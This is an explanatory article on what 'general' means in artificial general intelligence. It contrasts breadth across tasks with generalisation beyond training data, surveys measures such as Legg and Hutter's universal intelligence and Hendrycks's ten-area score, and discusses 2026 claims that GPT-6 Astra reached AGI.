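# Broad AI, generalisation beyond the training data, and the share of jobs automated as a milestone for AGI

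## Two meanings of "general" in artificial intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the generality of human intelligence, but people disagree about what that generality is. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, illustrated the disagreement in *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a Digital Disruption podcast interview recorded after OpenAI released GPT-5. He recalled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggesting that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might deserve the name AGI. Goertzel answered that people can call such a system what they want, and that it might be enormously useful to the economy. But he said that doing those jobs "by being trained in all of them" is a different ability from taking big leaps beyond the training.

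Cooking illustrates both abilities. A cook who has practised three hundred recipes many times and can serve any of them on request has breadth. Generalisation is the ability of another cook to walk into a strange kitchen, find no oven and a vegetable they have never seen, and make a good dinner after a taste or two. One person may well have both abilities. But a customer who only orders from the menu cannot tell which cook made the meal. A good deal of the argument about AGI concerns the same problem, because a system's performance on practised tasks does not show whether it can handle new ones.

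### Models, training and benchmarks

The central part of a modern AI system is a model, usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the output they wanted, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The standard method for working out these shifts is backpropagation. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that backpropagation in its usual form trains the whole network at once, which is why companies release numbered models, such as GPT-4 and then GPT-5, instead of a single digital mind that keeps learning. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, although the system can look things up and keep notes.

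Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, do most of their training by predicting the next word of a text. Developers then train them further on tasks they want done well, such as programming.

A system's training distribution is the range of examples and tasks it learned from, and how often each kind occurred. For a language model, English business letters are near the middle of this distribution, and a newly invented card game is outside it. A broad AI performs many different tasks well, even if only because its training distribution is huge. Strong generalisation means performing well, with little new data, on tasks that differ in kind from those in training.

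Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as fields where such systems did well, each only in its own domain. A narrow system can still be powerful. George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely form a sentence.

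Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that exams such as the SAT or the bar exam fail to distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. Passing the bar exam is decent evidence that a lawyer can also do things the exam left out. It is much weaker evidence for a model, because the model may have read thousands of similar questions with their answers.

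### A name coined against narrow systems

Goertzel got the term from Shane Legg, as he explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build powerful AI with broad, human-level capabilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for a better one. Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but none of the alternatives was better. He says the book came out in 2005, while IBM gives the date as 2007. Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

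One existing candidate was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it partly because its opposite is "weak AI", a needlessly dismissive label for a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was very strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel admits that the word is still awkward, since no real system will ever be good at everything.

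Some researchers also used the name to criticise other work in AI. Mitchell told Scientific American that it caught on among those who wanted to return to the field's original goal. They thought AI had narrowed to mastering single tasks, as in Deep Blue's famous victory over Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the name as "a pejorative". In her view, it divided colleagues into those pursuing the real goal and those wasting their time, although some of the narrow work on games later advanced the whole field.

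The people who launched the term define it in overlapping but not identical ways. Goertzel's informal definition is the ability to generalise about as well as people can. In a mathematical theory, general intelligence is the capacity to achieve arbitrary computable goals in arbitrary computable environments. Humans do badly by that standard. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions, which is a fair reason to prefer the human standard. In a reply reprinted in Gary Marcus's *AGI versus "broad, shallow intelligence"* (2025), Goertzel wrote that the early AGI community meant both a range of knowledge and capability like a typical person's and a human-like ability to carry experience over to very different situations. He added that no system centred on a language model that he had seen by then came remotely close to that ability.

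Legg's wording leans towards breadth. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI is "about generality", by which he means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. Read literally, that is a list of tasks that a machine could complete through breadth alone. The same is true of the scale described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, where minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks most people perform and full AGI covers everything up to new scientific theories and symphonies. Yet Legg has also endorsed a test from the AI researcher François Chollet, which Marcus quotes. On this test, AGI has arrived once it is no longer easy to think up problems that ordinary people can solve without prior training and AI models cannot. Legg's only amendment was to limit it to cognitive problems. The condition "without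 prior training" makes a large difference because it lets the examiner invent problems that are on no existing list of tasks.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, also asks for reliability. His 2022 definition, which he wrote after consulting Goertzel and Legg, requires an intelligence that is flexible, general, and as resourceful and dependable as people are. In a 2019 book, he and Ernest Davis had contrasted narrow systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with a general AI that could do any reasonable task it was given. Language models didn't fit this contrast because they attempt almost any task, so Marcus put them in a new category, "broad, shallow intelligence". Much of his evidence came from their mistakes on reworded riddles, and models have improved so much since 2025 that those examples are now weak evidence. The category still makes sense,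 since a system could be broad and shallow even if today's systems are not.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He told Musser that it came "when we started to have language", and in a 2023 essay he and Peter Norvig based that conclusion on what language models could do without direct training. On this argument, predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and after that a user can ask for more or less anything. The criterion is close to Goertzel's own, performance beyond what the system was taught. The two men disagree about how far beyond its training a model has to get, and perhaps also about how much is left outside the training distribution of a system trained on most of the internet. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, would instead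 judge a machine by how efficiently it learns. He thinks a truly intelligent machine should learn better than people do from far less reading.

### The claims of September 2026

For two decades this was mostly a dispute among specialists, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

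Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the announcement. He said AGI had turned out to be a "blurry thing", and that Astra, its predecessor or its successor might be the model that crosses most people's threshold. When the interviewer asked whether a real AGI would have to learn continuously, Brockman replied that it does not matter whether memory is stored in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes, as long as the system behaves like something that can learn and adapt to its user's needs. This is close to a criterion, though he gave no test for it. It is nearer to Goertzel's idea than to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work.

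Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", in a post that credited Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Huang sells the chips these models run on, which is reason enough to test his claim before accepting it. On the day of his post, however, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, and ten days later Google DeepMind still described AGI as close, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

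The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, published a reply, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), on 10 September. The reply points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and it concedes that no generally accepted empirical test of AGI exists. The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person.

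Those proposals measure very different things. To pass the coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. To pass the Lovelace test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do jobs that people do. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed scoring how well an agent adapts across computer-generated environments, and Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten dissimilar tasks and proposed that a system should complete at least eight. A machine could do very well on some of these tests and fail others, so a claim that it "passes a test of AGI" means little unless the test is named.

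Astra's record is strong and uneven. The AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also lists scores on unfamiliar puzzle games, which range from 62.7% to 99.9% depending on the software around the model. The Society counts these results as evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, its table lists only "Prior GPT evidence".

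The Society also distinguishes what Astra did from what another OpenAI system did. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The work had not yet been independently scrutinised when the Society wrote, but the Society counted it as relevant evidence of what OpenAI is developing. This does not show that Astra could have found the proof. Several systems can have abilities that no single one of them combines, so a company could cover a thousand tasks with a thousand narrow programs and still not have a general system.

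Where one system ends depends partly on packaging. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that the leading products already combine a language model with other tools, such as a Python interpreter and searchable stores of text, behind a single interface, and he approves of this. If a model can call on these tools unaided, it seems fair to credit the whole assembly. The same reasoning does not extend to a stronger model that the developer keeps in its laboratory, where Astra's users cannot reach it.

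Goertzel has tried Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is odd, since a system at the human level need not do anything that Goertzel can't. The second is the old claim about leaps beyond training, and one user's impression cannot settle it. Settling it first requires defining breadth and strong generalisation and deciding how to measure each. It also requires knowing whether training on enough tasks produces strong generalisation or whether breadth can keep growing without it, and whether either ability is tracked by the share of human jobs that machines can do, the figure Goertzel was responding to.

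## Breadth as performance across many tasks

Breadth is a weighted average. An evaluator lists the tasks of interest, gives each one a weight for how often it comes up or how much it counts, scores the system on each from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. With w(t) for the weight of a task t, f(t) for the system's score on it, and weights that sum to 1:

breadth = Σ w(t) × f(t)

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) express the same definition in terms of probability, with breadth as the expected score on a task drawn at random from a stated distribution. They call this "generality", but explain in a footnote that they mean performance across tasks, not generalisation in the sense of learning theory. The formula doesn't account for how a system achieved its scores, so a system that has practised every task has the same breadth as one that has seen none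 of them, if they perform equally well.

An average also lets a brilliant score make up for a terrible one. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, therefore adds a stricter measure, strict breadth. The evaluator decides what small share of tasks the system may fail, say 5%, and finds the highest score it reaches or beats on the remaining 95%. A system with a strict breadth of 0.7 scores at least 0.7 on all but one task in twenty. Majumdar also fixes a budget of computing power, memory, practice examples, time and tool calls, because a system given an hour is hard to compare with one given a month. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter still. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and sets a threshold for the worst result in each.

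### How the weights decide a ranking

Suppose that system A scores 95% on tasks from a published list and 10% on new ones, while system B scores 80% and 70%. If n is the share of tasks that are new, A's average is 95 − 85n and B's is 80 − 10n. A leads by 95 to 80 with no new tasks, and by 86.5 to 79 at n = 0.1. Both score 78 at n = 0.2, and B leads when the share is higher, although neither system has changed.

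The strict version reverses the ranking at a much smaller share of new tasks. This assumes that each system does equally well on every task of the same kind, and that the evaluator tolerates failure on 5% of tasks. When new tasks make up 5% or less, the evaluator can ignore them, and A wins by 95 to 80. At 6%, A's strict score drops to 10 and B's to 70, even though A's average is still almost 90. A buyer would then choose B unless they could accept an occasional severe failure.

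This example illustrates two general results that Majumdar proves. The first is that a system is general only relative to a stated distribution of tasks. The second is that an arbitrarily small change in that distribution can make the system fail the definition. The second result is mainly a problem for definitions with thresholds, because the plain average changes gradually. Each extra percentage point of new tasks lowers A's average by less than one point.

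In a workplace, n is how often something unfamiliar turns up, which someone could measure, but whoever defines AGI has to choose a value for it. On a fixed benchmark, n tends to drift towards 0 as the benchmark's questions, or similar ones, enter training data.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

One way to avoid a hand-picked list is to include everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is:

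Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, including ones that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ (mu) is one environment in that set.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, a number between 0 and 1.
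- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high one.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of program, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and continues it with 58. Agents that guess as most people do will, on average, score higher on this measure.

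Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it collects a high reward in one environment, chess, which has a small weight, and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a trivial learner would outscore it. This learner keeps a table of which action paid off after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and tries a random action one time in ten. They also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

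Υ measures breadth across an extremely long list of environments rather than generalisation. Learning plays a part, since nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, but the formula counts only the reward. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight. An agent whose designers had prepared it for just those environments could come close to the maximum score while failing everywhere else.

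It also cannot be used directly, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K can only be approximated. The choice of weights is open to dispute too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Without that reason, favouring simple environments is one choice among many, like the choice of n for systems A and B.

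### Levels and percentiles

Practical schemes compare machines with people instead. The best known is a grid of performance against generality, which Morris and colleagues (2023), including Legg, drew up at Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI*. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as virtuoso narrow AI, while the language models of about 2024 reached only emerging AGI.

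The grid's general column requires more than breadth. It covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", so a system that could do many different jobs but not learn new skills would not qualify. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with an extra column, "broad", between narrow and general. This column is for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across several domains. Its definition does not include learning new skills and is close to the sense of broad AI used here.

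Percentiles make the levels sound more exact than they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the grid with making generality explicit and grading autonomy separately, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. What counts as "most tasks" depends on how human work is divided into tasks. For example, a good writer would be competent at most tasks on a list of forty kinds of essay and one kind of plumbing problem.

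Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating narrow and general as a binary and propose five levels of generality above zero:

| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
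| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

They grade generality separately from autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals, so GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level of generality, although Sonnet could operate a computer and GPT-3.5 could only chat. The scale usefully separates range from strength. But it has only one step between a handful of domains and most domains, so it does little to distinguish current models.

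Morris and colleagues use depth to mean performance on a task. When Marcus calls language models "broad, shallow intelligence", he is referring to how they reach their answers. His example is the old riddle about getting people and goods across a river in a small boat. A deep system would solve it by reasoning about boats, rivers and people, and a shallow one by finding similar wording in its training data. The shallow system could still reach the 99th percentile if the riddles resembled those it was trained on.

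### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify breadth. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistics on mental tests. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score.

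| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

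GPT-5, which scored 57%, came out in August 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, so its score does not show how the systems of late 2026 perform. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests so that anyone can grade a system by hand with the best examinations available at the time, which means the method can remain useful after the scores are out of date.

On-the-spot reasoning is the area closest to generalisation, since it covers problems that a system cannot solve from learned habits alone. It makes up a tenth of the total, and if new tasks get that weight, system A beats system B. Long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new information, arguably also counts as part of new tasks. Including both would raise the weight to 20%, at which A and B tie. In this example, the ranking depends on the decision to weight all ten areas equally. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that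 other weightings could be reasonable. One of their co-authors, Marcus, calls some of these decisions "fairly arbitrary" in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* and adds that benchmarks can be gamed. Hendrycks and colleagues' defence against gaming is to reword the questions or use similar but distinct ones.

The total can also hide a missing ability. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a huge transcript at every step. This works for a while, but it comes to require a lot of computation and fails on jobs that build up weeks of context. Whether this counts as a contortion is debatable, because people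 keep notes too. Brockman takes the opposite view in his remark about scratchpads, that it makes no difference where the memory is kept.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If the comparison holds, it supports requiring a minimum score on every faculty rather than adding the scores together. Google DeepMind has since moved towards this approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which also lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that DeepMind's researchers suggest an AGI would have to do at least as well on all ten as the median person in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests measure worst.

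Scoring a model by its lowest result also has a drawback, because it can hide progress in other abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero this way on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, because neither could store long-term memories, even though GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4.

Averages can also mislead by hiding where a system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that, of two systems with the same average, one may fail on trivial tasks and the other on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and, following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, call a system more general the more its successes cluster at the easy end before a clean decline. A system that proves theorems but miscounts letters would score low on this measure. But a weak system that solved every trivial task and nothing else would count as highly general, so the measure is useful only alongside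 the average.

A gap of this kind is less of a worry in people, because the g factor lets psychologists infer a good deal from a short test about abilities it leaves out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the research on human mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on that research, but a sum of ten scores is not a g factor, and GPT-5's full marks in mathematics did not indicate how good its memory was.

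### Is any list general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the search for a general list is a mistake. They rely partly on Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. For example, a hidden rule might assign yes or no to each of ten inputs, and a learner might have seen nine of the answers. For every possible rule that gives yes for the tenth input, another gives no and has the same nine other answers. If all rules count equally, any learner will be right about the tenth answer half the time, no better than a coin flip.

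The theorem therefore rules out ranking learners over all problems when the problems are weighted equally. It does not apply to measures with unequal weights, such as Legg and Hutter's. Goldfeder and colleagues separately object to that measure because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This is a fair point about engineering, but a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

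Goldfeder and colleagues object to human-centred lists because people are not general either. Evolution made humans good at what survival required and left them unaware of most of what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can now beat him. They conclude that definitions like Hendrycks's or Morris's contradict themselves, because these definitions use a specialised animal as the model of generality.

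Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. On their view a brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about what a brain could do without those limits. The charge of contradiction is also much weaker if "general" is shorthand for "as broad as a human", which is how Hendrycks and colleagues use it. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply, and say that the name of a field's final goal is worth arguing about because a human yardstick could narrow the research.

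In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, an idea close to one François Chollet proposed in 2019. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, since a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably predict structures less well than one built only for that. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program. They allow that a broad system might keep up by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. This makes their prediction hard to test, because any successful generalist could turn out to be made of specialised parts.

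The proposal shifts the problem of weights to the choice of which new skills to time the system on. The definition also refers to tasks with "utility", a term that Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open. The proposal's advantage is that a system gets no credit for having practised the list beforehand.

### Human-level already, or just strange?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks came to the opposite conclusion in a 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that it does. They judge intelligence by what a system can do, and do not require a body, agency or autonomy. Their position on breadth is stronger than critics tend to admit, because a human-level standard should be one that humans meet, and no single person is good at law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages at once. Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% is also higher than an ordinary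 person would score. They describe it as the score of a highly proficient individual who has mastered every area, and say that a college degree would not be enough to reach it. It is unclear where a typical adult would score on their scale, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

There is also evidence against them. Kahn reported in March 2026 that DeepMind's researchers had found models better than most people at mathematics and factual recall but far worse than the average person at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. Whether such a system is at the human level depends on whether its strengths can offset its weaknesses, as they can if its scores are averaged but not if its lowest score decides.

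In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that it can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. One scoring model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but an equally plausible model with different weightings would give a very different result. They contrast people's "familiar intelligence" with the "strange intelligence" of AI, which can be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another, and can show great insight in a field while also making mistakes there that hardly any person would make.

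Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore argue that a ridiculous mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that humans lack it. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes that no person would notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifiers never learned the concept, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others which suggest that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. By the same argument, a machine's high score on an IQ test is no evidence that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

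Some comparisons are still possible, although this argument is persuasive about single numbers and single tests. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, its overall score will be at least as high however the tasks are weighted. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas, so it was the broader system on that list under any weighting, even though the figure of 57% depends on weighting the areas equally. Systems A and B cannot be ordered this way, because A is better at the tasks on the list and B is better at the new ones.

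## Generalisation beyond the training data

System B beat system A on new tasks, but tasks can be new in several ways, some much harder to handle than others. *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) opens with an example that illustrates the differences, a spam filter. Its developers train it on emails that one group of users have marked as spam or not spam, and then want it to work for somebody else.

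### New emails, new users and new rules

The easiest case is a new email to one of the same users. This email wasn't in the training data, but it comes from the same distribution. Developers test for this ability by setting some emails aside before training and scoring the filter on them afterwards. They can't rely on the training emails because a large network can memorise its examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks learned completely random labels without a mistake. There was no pattern to find, so the networks must have memorised the labels. Yet the same kind of network also did well on unseen examples when the labels were real. A network can therefore get a perfect score on its training examples by memorising them or by learning a pattern.

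The inputs can also shift while the rule stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A lawyer who starts using the filter may get long emails full of contract terms but agree with the earlier users about what spam is. *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) examines a higher-stakes case. Extreme rainfall is rare in the records AI weather models learn from, and climate change may bring storms outside the historical range, although the physics will be the same.

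It matters whether legal emails made up 1% of the training set or none of it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) distinguishes density generalisation, which is coping with familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions, from support generalisation, which is coping with inputs that training never included. Developers usually respond to both problems by enlarging the training set until the system rarely meets anything new. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that this works by reducing how much the system has to generalise.

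A change in what counts as spam is worse, because nothing in the emails would show that the filter's answers are now wrong. For example, another user might get exactly the same mail as the original users but regard newsletters as spam. Tian (2024) calls this posterior drift in *Lecture 2*.

Finally, someone might ask for a different kind of task, such as drafting a reply. A program that can only output "spam" or "not spam" can't attempt this, but a language model can. It therefore makes sense to ask how well language models do on tasks that differ in kind from their training.

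### What the error bound guarantees

Ben-David and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers both shifted inputs and changed rules. They call the place where the training examples come from the source, and the place where the system will be used the target. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of working from limited samples, their bound is:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

- The source error is how often the filter is wrong about the original users' mail.
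- d is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. For any two rules that the learner could have chosen, compare how often they disagree about the old mail with how often they disagree about the new mail. The largest such gap, over all pairs of rules, is ½d.
- λ (lambda) is the combined error of the best single rule for both. This is the rule with the lowest total when its source error and target error are added together, and λ is that total.

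Suppose the filter misclassifies 3% of the old mail, ½d is 5 percentage points, and the best single rule misclassifies 1% of the old mail and 1% of the lawyer's. The filter will then misclassify at most 3 + 5 + 2 = 10% of the lawyer's mail. On the old mail, the filter and the best rule can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 4% of the time. On the lawyer's mail, they can disagree at most 5 points more often, or 9% of the time. The best rule is itself wrong on 1% of that mail, so the filter is wrong on at most 10%.

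Developers can estimate d without knowing which of the lawyer's emails are spam. They train a second classifier to tell old mail from new, and if it often gets them wrong, the divergence is small. They can't estimate λ this way, because λ depends on the correct labels for the new mail.

This is why the bound guarantees little when the rule changes. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of the mail of the user who regards them as spam. The divergence is zero, since this user and the original ones get the same mail. But any single rule will misclassify each newsletter for either this user or the original ones, so λ is at least 30%. Even if the best single rule makes no other mistakes, the limit on the target error is 3 + 0 + 30 = 33%. A filter can reach this limit. If it lets every newsletter through and makes its usual mistakes on other emails, it will misclassify 33% of this user's mail.

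*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, the target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" for everything between −0.5 and 1.5. One rule is therefore perfect for both. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes both sets run from 0 to 1. This removes the divergence, but "yes" is now right above 0.5 for the source and below 0.5 for the target. Any rule that is right about a number in one set is wrong about the same number in the other, so λ is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. The example was a warning to researchers who trained networks to remove the differences between two sets of inputs, because the network may need those differences to get the answers right.

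The bound describes only the worst case, so a system can still do well when the bound is high. The divergence also depends on which rules the learner can represent. If the only rules available are "always yes" and "always no", the divergence between any two sets of inputs is zero. A network flexible enough to represent almost any rule can detect almost any difference between two sets, so its guarantee is weaker.

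The obvious remedy for a changed rule is to collect examples of the new one. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise a weighted mixture of source error and target error, and show that the distance between source and target matters less as the weight on the target examples grows. A good learner might need only a few newsletters that the new user has marked as spam, while a poor one might need thousands. The bound for a filter trained only on the source does not measure this difference.

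### Chollet's degrees of generalisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) centres its definition of intelligence on this kind of learning. It distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how unfamiliar a situation a system can handle.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible move |
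| Local | New cases from a known distribution, after many similar examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A household robot that can make coffee in a strange kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans |

Chollet's "broad generalisation" differs from broad AI, because a system might do ten thousand tasks it has practised and still generalise only locally on each. Strong generalisation is closest to what he calls "extreme generalisation".

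Chollet also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. An engineer who has studied a type of puzzle can write the method into a program, which will then solve puzzles it has never encountered. The program generalises in what Chollet calls the system-centric sense, but the engineer did the difficult part. Developer-aware generalisation requires a situation that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. A public benchmark can't test for this, because developers can prepare for all of its tasks. He therefore kept private 200 of the tasks in ARC, his collection of puzzles.

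### Efficiency at acquiring skills

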